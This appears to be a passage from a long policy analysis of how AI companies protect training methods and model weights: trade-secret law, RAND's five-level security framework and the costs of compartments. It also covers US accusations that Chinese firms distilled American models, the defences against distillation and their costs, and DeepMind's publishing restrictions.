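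An engineer who leaves Google after five years on its AI chips can use general skills at any new employer, such as knowing how to find a fault in a network of thousands of chips. The exact instruction set of an unreleased TPU remains a trade secret even if the engineer has memorised it. Knowledge of which chip layouts Google tried and abandoned can also be a trade secret, but a court can hardly require the engineer to try those layouts again.

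Some American courts have dealt with this problem by blocking people from taking a new job when it would inevitably lead them to use their old employer's secrets. California's courts rejected that approach in 2002. Federal law also prevents judges in civil trade-secret cases from blocking someone from taking a job merely because of what the person knows; judges need evidence that the person threatens to misuse it. Copied files are the most obvious evidence, and xAI alleged that Li had taken some.

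As a result, the law protects documents far better than it protects what people remember. Prosecutors told Ding's jury that he could lawfully have left Google and started a company in China. He might have built much of Zhisuan from experience, though perhaps less than his slides promised. A recruiter had told him that one company worried Google's engineers might struggle elsewhere because its systems were so specialised. An investor who rejected his project in 2023 wanted more detail on how it would work. The files he took could have supplied that detail, but prosecutors also used them as evidence to convict him.

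## RAND's plan for keeping training methods secret

Trade-secret law can punish an engineer who copies files, but it does little about one who explains a training method to a stranger at a conference. A company that wants to keep the method secret has to prevent that conversation or make sure the engineer knows only part of the method. On 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND published a framework for doing this. They describe what it would probably take to keep a particular insight from a particular kind of attacker, and leave companies to decide which insights are worth that effort.

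### What makes an insight hard to guard

Small ideas are harder to guard than large ones because one person can memorise them. A new prompt format fits in a few sentences, but nobody could memorise a complete training pipeline. Ideas are also harder to guard when more people need to know them. A small team can keep its plans for a future design to itself, but a trick that makes training more stable is useless until the engineers who run the training jobs know about it.

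The medium in which an insight is recorded or remembered affects how a thief can steal it. A thief can photograph a slide made for executives, but has to get a researcher to talk if the idea exists only in that researcher's memory. Insights also differ in how visible they are from outside. Anyone who used OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could see the general idea, whereas a subtle change to the training procedure may leave no visible sign.

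An insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and its shelf life. The transformer works in many kinds of model, whereas a trick for one company's own chips is of little use to a rival with different ones. An insight's shelf life ends when something better comes along or somebody else has the same idea. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within months. Whatever OpenAI still kept secret about o1 was therefore worth stealing for only a short time.

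Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't count on its most valuable insights being the hardest to steal.

### How the researchers reached their conclusions

The RAND team consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts judged which attacks would be feasible for attackers of different strengths and how well defenders could prevent them. The team turned yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5 and compared the two sets of scores to find where its draft security levels were too weak or too strict. It also interviewed eight experts at length and searched the literature for real cases.

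Adding up the experts' yes-or-no answers shows how many thought an attack was possible, not how often it would succeed. The appendix cited for the full scores is about something else, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. The choice of experts is a bigger weakness. Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety, while most worked in security, so the group was better placed to judge how spies operate than how much a rule would slow research.

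### Why people are the easiest route

The RAND catalogue lists 44 methods of attack in nine categories. Four cover familiar kinds of hacking: running malicious code, misusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, human intelligence (which includes bribery and seduction), surveillance and interception, physical intrusion, and attacks through suppliers.

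The team took 38 attack methods from RAND's 2024 work on model weights and added six. Five of the six involve watching people, listening to them, getting them to talk, or learning from those who have left. A spy who bugs a meeting room may record a training method directly, whereas stealing weights would still require breaking into a server.

The experts thought that some attacks would work even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, because they depend on the defender's mistakes. Employees leave passwords exposed, administrators misconfigure systems, and former staff may not realise that something they remember is a secret. AI researchers are also used to discussing their work, so a spy's question at a poster session wouldn't stand out. Many work at home, in shared offices or while travelling, where their employer has little control over who can see the screen.

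These are judgements about what could happen, not counts of past incidents. In the best-documented AI theft so far, Linwei Ding copied documents. The best-documented case may involve copying partly because copied files leave evidence and conversations usually don't.

### Five levels of protection

Each level in the framework should stop a stronger attacker than the one before, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

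| Level | Attacker | Main additions | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Software that looks for intrusions on laptops and networks | Hardly any |
| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted disks, access according to job, exit procedures, an informal rule that teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Staff sometimes have to ask for information |
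| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with code names, monitoring for unusual behaviour, a ban on personal devices and USB sticks | Noticeably slower collaboration |
| 4 | A state operation with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, systems cut off from the internet, shielded rooms | Limits on travel and remote work, reviews of publications, reporting of some personal relationships |
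| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings and separate suppliers for different compartments, staff with security clearances | No remote work, tighter travel limits, possibly living on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who helps choose training data. Another team has a secret recipe for training models with much less computing power, and Chen needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data. In a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1 the company encrypts and logs the chat, but Chen can still open the other team's files, and so can anyone who steals her password.

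At level 2, Chen asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary that omits the recipe. At level 3, a member of the recipe team writes the summary for a specific, authorised transfer. Monitoring software raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. Level 4 requires two people to approve the transfer. Chen's copy contains a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked, and her computer restricts the export of anything she writes from it.

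At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through administrators who are not cleared for the technical content. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device at an agreed place.

Chen gets an answer in every version of the story, so it probably understates how much compartments hinder research. She already knows that the recipe exists and what to ask about it, but a researcher who doesn't know about the other team's work can't put in a request. Follow-up questions are easy at level 2, but at level 5 each one also has to go through the whole procedure.

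At Level 5, a company would also restrict certain insights to staff cleared by a single country, such as the United States, and would not routinely share them with foreign nationals. Many of the best AI researchers in America come from China, so a company that adopted this rule would probably lose much of its talent or have to keep its best ideas from those researchers.

The facilities could take years to build, and companies might need government help with them. Few insights stay valuable that long, so a company would have to start building before it knew which secrets it would be protecting.

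The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, the need for compartments and the danger from insiders, but they disagreed about physical security. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential against foreign states.

They also disagreed about whether a company's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption caused by strict security. Both sides generally accepted that strict measures would greatly reduce productivity, and that strong security was necessary to stop the strongest attackers. The panel included only one AI researcher, so it was poorly placed to judge what the insights were worth.

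### Why weights are easier to lock away

RAND had used the same five attackers in its 2024 report on model weights, but weights are a file, and a company can do much more to isolate a file than an idea. At level 2 for weights, the company keeps them on servers and never on laptops. At level 3, authorised staff work with them through software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and level 5 puts the weights on a completely isolated network, except when the model is serving customers.

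Limits on the flow of data protect model weights better than training methods. A leading model's weights can take up a terabyte or more. If hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to transfer, while a page of text describing a training method would take a few thousandths of a second. Some experts consulted for the 2024 report considered such limits extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would fail and interfere with normal work.

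They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unrealistic. A good interface makes this dispute less important for weights, but nobody can apply a training method without learning at least part of it.

A company might therefore reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, to use an example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. It couldn't guard only the insights, because a thief can work out some of them by studying the weights.

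Companies don't publish which level they have reached. The speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security* guessed that most frontier companies had roughly finished level 2 for weights and were moving into level 3. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 for weights unattainable. A draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since tried to set requirements for data centres at that level. Even if companies meet those requirements, their staff will still know the training methods.

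### What a lead in methods is worth

The value of stolen methods depends on how long the thief would otherwise have had to wait for them. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, the gain from methods that are m months ahead is:

gain = 2^(m/8)

Methods 16 months ahead are two halvings ahead, so stealing them gives a fourfold gain. The thief can get the same result with a quarter of the computing power, or do as much with its existing chips as it previously could with four times as many. If another company publishes the methods eight months after the theft, the thief saves only eight months of waiting and its initial gain is twofold. If publication is four months away, the initial gain is about 40%.

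The table compares this rate with a lower and a higher one from the newer estimates discussed below.

| Months the thief would have waited | Efficiency grows 1.6-fold a year | Computing need halves every 8 months | Efficiency grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 21.5 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Sixteen months is probably too long for most methods today. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. If better American methods accounted for the whole seven-month gap, stealing them would be worth a factor of 1.8.

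But some of the American lead comes from having more chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of methods grows about threefold a year and the computing power used in training about fivefold. Together that makes a fifteenfold increase a year, or about fivefold in seven months (15^(7/12) ≈ 4.9). An American company that used five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival could therefore be seven months ahead with no better methods. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Those totals don't show how much went into any one model, and Chinese companies may also have caught up by training their models on the answers of American ones. Still, the lead in methods could well be shorter than seven months.

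### Is eight months still the right figure?

The eight-month figure is based on language models released between 2012 and 2023 and is equivalent to about 2.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, but that also comes from a 2024 study, so it doesn't show whether the figure holds for newer models.

Some newer studies give similar results using other methods. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of running open models at the same performance fell about threefold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5-fold, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests, gives sixfold.

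Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance of between twofold and fiftyfold. Across that range, a 16-month lead could be worth from 2.5 times to more than 180 times the computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, with the computing power needed halving every two months. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same.

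Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Ho suspects that most of the progress comes from better training data, including text written by other models. Gundlach's low figure excludes gains from better data. If Ho is right, someone who steals a description of a training method but not the data would gain much less than one would expect from the headline rates.

Gundlach and colleagues give another reason for caution in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small models with old and new methods and measured how much computing power each improvement saved. Replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer accounted for 72% of the gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 computing levels. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Google researchers had published both ideas. The past rate of progress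 therefore largely reflects public ideas, and we can't infer from it how much companies now keep secret.

The saving also depended on scale. According to Ho, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Thieves with few chips would therefore gain much less from an idea like this than a large company would. The figures for leading models are uncertain because the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ calculations and the researchers extrapolated from them to 10²³.

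Most of these estimates also capture little of the training that companies do after a model has learned from its main body of text. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models, which depend on such training, brought roughly a tenfold gain on some tests. Companies disclose little about this work, so their most valuable secrets may be in this area. The eight-month figure is a reasonable middle estimate for rough calculations, but it is too rough a basis for a billion-dollar security programme.

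### What compartments cost

Suppose a company has 20 unpublished insights and divides them equally among four compartments. A spy in one compartment can take five insights instead of 20. But 20 insights form 190 pairs, and only 40 lie within a single compartment. Researchers who stay in their own compartments will never see the other 150 pairs together. Most pairs are probably useless, but recognising a useful one requires someone who knows both ideas.

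The company could let a few senior people see everything. They would find some of the useful combinations, but they would also become the best targets for foreign spies. The RAND framework rules this out at level 5 for the most sensitive compartments.

A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code creates a similar problem, because it may show one team's methods to another. Security staff at frontier companies raised this risk with the RAND researchers. Giving each compartment its own assistant would prevent this, but the company would lose a tool that might find connections its employees cannot.

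Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not measure how much compartments hinder research. The best-known evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves wanted each worker to know only what their own job required. But Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, secured regular meetings where its scientists could discuss the whole problem.

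The physicist Richard Feynman described the effect of secrecy in a 1975 lecture, "Los Alamos from Below". He ran a group of young technicians who did calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they began inventing better procedures and solved nine problems in three months. Feynman also recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant stored the material dangerously because nobody had told them how little of it could start a chain reaction in water.

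These stories come from one man, who told them 30 years after the events. The technicians were also working under unusually strict secrecy, whereas a level 3 company would still tell its engineers what they were building. But the stories show that people can fail to ask for information because they don't know they need it, which is the weakness in the story of Dr Chen.

Los Alamos also shows the risk of openness. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, which it copied for its first nuclear test in 1949. Tighter compartments might have reduced what he could pass on, but probably not by enough. Fuchs worked on the theory of that design, so any sensible division of the laboratory would still have given him access to the most valuable secret.

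Whether strict security is worthwhile depends on the size of a company's lead. If security slows its research by a fifth and its rivals don't slow down, the company loses 2.4 months of its lead every year. A company 16 months ahead would take more than six and a half years to lose as much this way as it would from a single theft of everything it knows, while a company four months ahead would take 20 months. The one-fifth is a made-up figure, since nobody knows the real one, and few thieves would get everything. But with leads as short as they seem to be now, levels 4 and 5 make sense only for a small number of insights that outsiders can't observe and are unlikely to discover soon. The informal sharing rules of level 2 slow research so little that almost any frontier company should want them.

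## Copying models through their public services

A company can use strict compartments to keep a training method from most of its own staff, but anyone with an account can read what the finished model writes. A rival can collect those answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. In 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. China rejects the accusation, and American specialists disagree about how much the companies gained.

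### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation trains a "student" model to predict the text that a "teacher" model produces. Both models write one token at a time, and before each token they assign a probability to every token they could write next. In the version that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns from all of these probabilities. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training adjusts the student to make this number as small as possible:

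loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and training adds up the losses at every position in the text. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

A customer usually sees only the token w that the teacher chose. The formula then shrinks to one term:

loss = −log q(w)

Suppose a text begins "The patient probably has", and the teacher model gives flu a probability of 60%, a cold 30% and pneumonia 10%. A student model with access to these probabilities gets all three numbers from one example. With only the text, it gets one illness per answer, most often flu, so it can learn the same probabilities but much more slowly. It would need about 900 answers to estimate the 10% for pneumonia to within about a percentage point.

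Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that American services don't release enough information for the 2015 distillation method, so their rivals can use only the text the services produce.

The most valuable text for training a student model is the reasoning trace, the steps that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, from which the student learns almost nothing about how to solve the next one. The trace may contain thousands of tokens of attempts, checks and corrections, and the student learns to predict them all. American companies usually hide the full traces for this reason.

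AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small example. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

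A rival can also use a stronger model to clean its training data or grade its own model's attempts at a task. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, counts both as distillation, though the rival's model does not have to imitate the stronger model's text in either case. Grading matters most for complicated work. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large codebase has been correctly translated into another programming language.

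### What carries over

Distillation works best for giving a model a skill it lacks. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert cites a physics test on which American models are far ahead. A rival could collect good answers to similar problems and use them to start training its own model in that skill. A model trained this way also picks up habits of phrasing, which Lambert thinks is why some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model.

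A distiller still has to build a model, unlike someone who steals the weights file of a finished one. The student must already have learned from a huge body of text. After distillation, its developer normally needs a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the approaches that worked. Most of the computing power in this stage goes into generating the attempts, which the model has to do itself. Lambert also notes that the strongest teacher is often not the best one, and that some teachers' answers unexpectedly make a student worse.

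Another weakness, noted in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), is that copying a trained model's behaviour works badly on tasks with many steps, even if the copy comes close on benchmarks. A copy that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, while an original at 99.9% will do so 90% of the time. After a mistake, the copy may be in a situation that the original's answers never covered.

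The teacher's safeguards may not carry over to the student model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a student can acquire strong coding skills with little of the accompanying safety training. The student's developer could add its own safeguards.

### Anthropic's figures

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, which it does not sell in China. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges, each a question and its answer, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The shares below are calculated from a total of 16.55 million, the sum of the three companies' figures.

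| Company | Exchanges | Share | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | The data matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Technical traces, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions and said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The evidence sounds strong, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records.

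The average account had about 690 exchanges. Anthropic gave no dates for these campaigns, but it did for a later one. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer using Claude could easily reach. Anthropic therefore has to look for similar requests across many accounts.

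Lambert estimated that the exchanges in the February disclosure totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He considered this enough to meaningfully improve a model, since the comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Anthropic's list price for output from its mid-range Sonnet models was then $15 per million tokens, so 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, which is very little for a company that can't buy enough chips to generate such data itself.

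DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies, but it took so little data that Lambert expected a negligible effect on its next model. CNAS overlooks this when it argues that the total, even divided among the three, exceeds "by orders of magnitude" one of the datasets behind DeepSeek's R1 model. Epoch AI put that dataset at 6.4 billion tokens. By Lambert's method, MiniMax took 20 to 50 times as much, but DeepSeek took less than four billion tokens.

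Two other American companies made similar disclosures that month. OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect answers, according to Just Security. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models.

### The April memorandum and the September advisory

The White House took up the companies' complaint on 23 April. In a memorandum to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop good practice with them and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad.

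Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought these steps were reasonable but unlikely to stop Chinese laboratories. He compared them to twenty years of ineffective measures against intellectual property theft. He would have preferred tighter limits on chip exports, which the memorandum left out.

Kratsios also conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reports. He was concerned that they appear to match American models on some tests at a fraction of the cost. In July he accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, but praised "legitimate" distillation as vital to open innovation (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

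On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies from Anthropic's disclosure. The agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the advisory as saying that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

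The advisory's allegations about each company are unusually detailed. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the main ones: Alibaba wanted to improve Qwen at customer service and carrying out tasks, StepFun wanted coding skills, Z.AI used billions of tokens to develop its models' reasoning, and Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

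The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That may be true, but most of the models they say DeepSeek distilled came out too late to affect that figure. DeepSeek released V3, the model with the $5.6 million cost, in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all came out after that, so DeepSeek could have used them only to train later versions of its models. Some of the GPT-4 models on the list are old enough to have been used for V3.

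The claim about Fable 5 has a similar problem, because Anthropic announced that model on 9 June 2026, only about five weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher model, though it could help later models.

It is also unclear how much the agencies found out for themselves. Their account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours repeats Anthropic's disclosure. The agencies presumably have intelligence that the companies lack, but the advisory should not count as fully independent confirmation.

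According to the advisory, the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory.

### The Chinese replies

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander". After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its own efforts and told Washington to stop its smears. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that Mao addressed none of the allegations about particular companies. None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

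The Commerce Ministry had given a fuller reply in July, after the accusation against Moonshot. CSET's English translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, records the ministry's argument that the charges had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard. The ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too.

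*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that had recently launched products based on Chinese models. The comparison with Chinese labs' use of American models is only partly fair, because these Chinese models were open and owners of open models generally allow such use, whereas Anthropic forbids it and does not offer Claude in China.

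At private talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned Chinese officials that some of the collecting could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials replied that distillation was standard practice and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no firm commitment, AsiaOne reports.

Distillation is standard practice. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds it throughout the training recipes of 2026's leading models, mostly to pass skills between a company's own models. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the phrase "distillation attack" will taint all distillation work, including academic research, but he accepts that companies should stop rivals from extracting hidden information.

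Chinese companies also differ in how they treat distillation. Pekingnology's *ByteDance's Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* cites anonymous insiders who say TikTok's owner introduced the ban in 2023. The blog Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, describes distillation as a shortcut for independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and MiniMax. China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay experts to write training data, and these laboratories lack the customer data of a company like Alibaba. Anthropic's letter about Alibaba weakens this explanation, because Alibaba has plenty of data and, if the letter is right, ran the largest distillation campaign.

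### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other factors.

CNAS explains that nobody can measure how much distillation has helped Chinese models, because researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the companies have. Comparing finished models does not help much either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which are probably easy to distil, but Chinese companies may have put most of their effort into those skills because customers pay for them.

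CNAS nevertheless infers a large effect, because well-run companies are unlikely to go to this trouble for nothing. That shows that they expect some benefit, but the effort is cheap enough to make sense even if the benefit is modest. If 400 billion tokens cost $6 million, distillation could pay for itself while accounting for only a small part of a company's progress.

Lambert's view is more convincing because it rests on how the models are built. He thinks distillation accounted for more of a model's final performance before 2025, when developers relied more on imitating good answers. Since then they have expanded reinforcement learning, which a rival's answers can help start but cannot replace. Developers can also now lawfully train on the answers of good open models instead of those of Claude or GPT. In February he said it was fair for Anthropic to worry, but he did not consider distillation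 crucial to the Chinese companies' later-stage training.

The companies making the accusations have money at stake. Chinese open models undercut them on price, and customers may hesitate to buy a model that officials describe as stolen. Osmonbekov (2026) connected the dispute with Alibaba to Anthropic's planned share listing, because investors want to know whether rivals can cheaply copy what the company sells. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and the disclosure helps that cause. If Chinese progress depends on American models, that progress is no longer evidence that the controls have failed.

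Anthropic argues that distillation at scale needs advanced chips. Training the student model does need them, but the teacher model's answers are generated in American data centres, so distillation also lets a company get around part of its chip shortage. This is why Reuters presents it as a threat to export controls.

Critics also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, since American AI companies trained their models on other people's work without asking. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This is a reason to treat Anthropic's figures as one side's evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong.

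### What the defences cost

Companies can make distillation harder, but every measure also affects people who have done nothing wrong.

Identity checks make it harder to open accounts under false names. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says people abused most often. Students and independent researchers rely on the same programmes, so they now have more to prove before they can start work. Some will have no institution to vouch for them.

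Detection software looks for large numbers of similar requests aimed at one skill. Even a good detector will flag many honest customers, because they far outnumber the fraudulent ones. Suppose a service has ten million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and nearly 100,000 honest ones. Researchers who test models are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, since a benchmark consists of many similar questions. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every method it lists also has harmless uses.

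Hiding a model's reasoning denies people copying the model the best training material, but it also makes it harder for customers to see why an answer is wrong and gives academics less to study. Google used to show Gemini's full reasoning but later hid it. Lambert recalls that some prominent early research on reasoning had depended on Gemini's visible reasoning.

More troublingly, the September advisory recommends that companies quietly give suspected distillers worse or altered answers, for instance with less reasoning, because a warning would help them adapt. The agencies want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any such change, but a company can only do this if it recognises them. An evaluator it missed could publish wrong results about how capable or safe the model is. In the example above, the company would also be secretly selling worse answers to nearly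 100,000 honest customers, who could complain if their accounts were blocked but might not notice that their answers had changed.

Companies can also warn one another about suspected copying. This helps because a rival may use American models through several companies and cloud providers, each of which sees only part of the activity. But cloud providers promise customers privacy. Amazon, for example, guarantees that it doesn't share customers' questions or the model's answers with the model's developer. American companies also worry that sharing information could break competition law or the Stored Communications Act, which limits what they may disclose about customers. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may exchange technical signs of distillation without the text of anyone's questions. A customer whom one company wrongly suspects could lose access to all of them, so any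 system for sharing warnings needs a way to appeal.

The most effective defence would be for AI companies to stop selling direct access to their best models and offer them only inside their own products. Lambert doubts that any leading company will give up that business. Thousands of other firms build their software on this access, and they would lose far more than those copying the models.

### Is it espionage?

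OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, so distillation often breaks a contract. AsiaOne says that distillation is not illegal, which is true of the technique itself, but the way a company gets the answers can still break the law. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud or unauthorised access to a computer.

Other laws are harder to apply. American copyright protects only works with a human author, so companies can't easily claim it for a model's answers. Export controls don't help much, because the Commerce Department does not currently treat answering questions over the internet as exporting a controlled item. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish unauthorised distillation, which suggests its members were dissatisfied with existing law.

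Trade-secret law might cover some cases. Federal law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they acquired lawfully, but not to obtain it by misrepresentation, which could include opening accounts under false names. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a dispute over insurance quotes, a federal appeals court held that copying a large part of a database by machine can be improper even if anyone may ask for a single quote. An AI company would still have to identify the secret. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate than ordinary answers, which are a poor one, because the company deliberately withholds the reasoning but sells the answers to millions of people.

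Espionage, in the sense of covertly acquiring protected knowledge for a state or its firms, is harder to establish. The false accounts were covert, and hidden reasoning is arguably protected. But the evidence published so far shows companies collecting answers to improve their own products, and the agencies allege only that Beijing probably knew. On that evidence, an espionage case against Moonshot or MiniMax would lack proof of intent to benefit the Chinese government, as the case against Linwei Ding did.

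"Fraud" and "breach of contract" describe most of this conduct better than "espionage" does, and they lead to more useful remedies. A company that treats distillation as espionage will be inclined to screen its customers by nationality, although the 24,000 accounts were fraudulent regardless of their holders' nationality. Treating it as fraud lets the company concentrate on false identities and coordinated accounts, without targeting a Chinese student in Boston who pays for Claude.

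## Papers held back and model weights released

A company can read a rival's papers or download an open-weight model without paying or hiding its identity. To distil a rival's model, it has to pay for the model's answers and usually has to hide who it is. Developers decide for themselves which papers and weights to release. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has tightened its control over papers, while DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies have given away the weights of powerful models.

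### DeepMind's publishing rules

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's evidence came from seven current and former DeepMind scientists. They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the aim was to protect the company's lead.

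DeepMind places a six-month embargo on certain papers and requires researchers to get several approvals before they can publish, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers block some papers altogether, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models.

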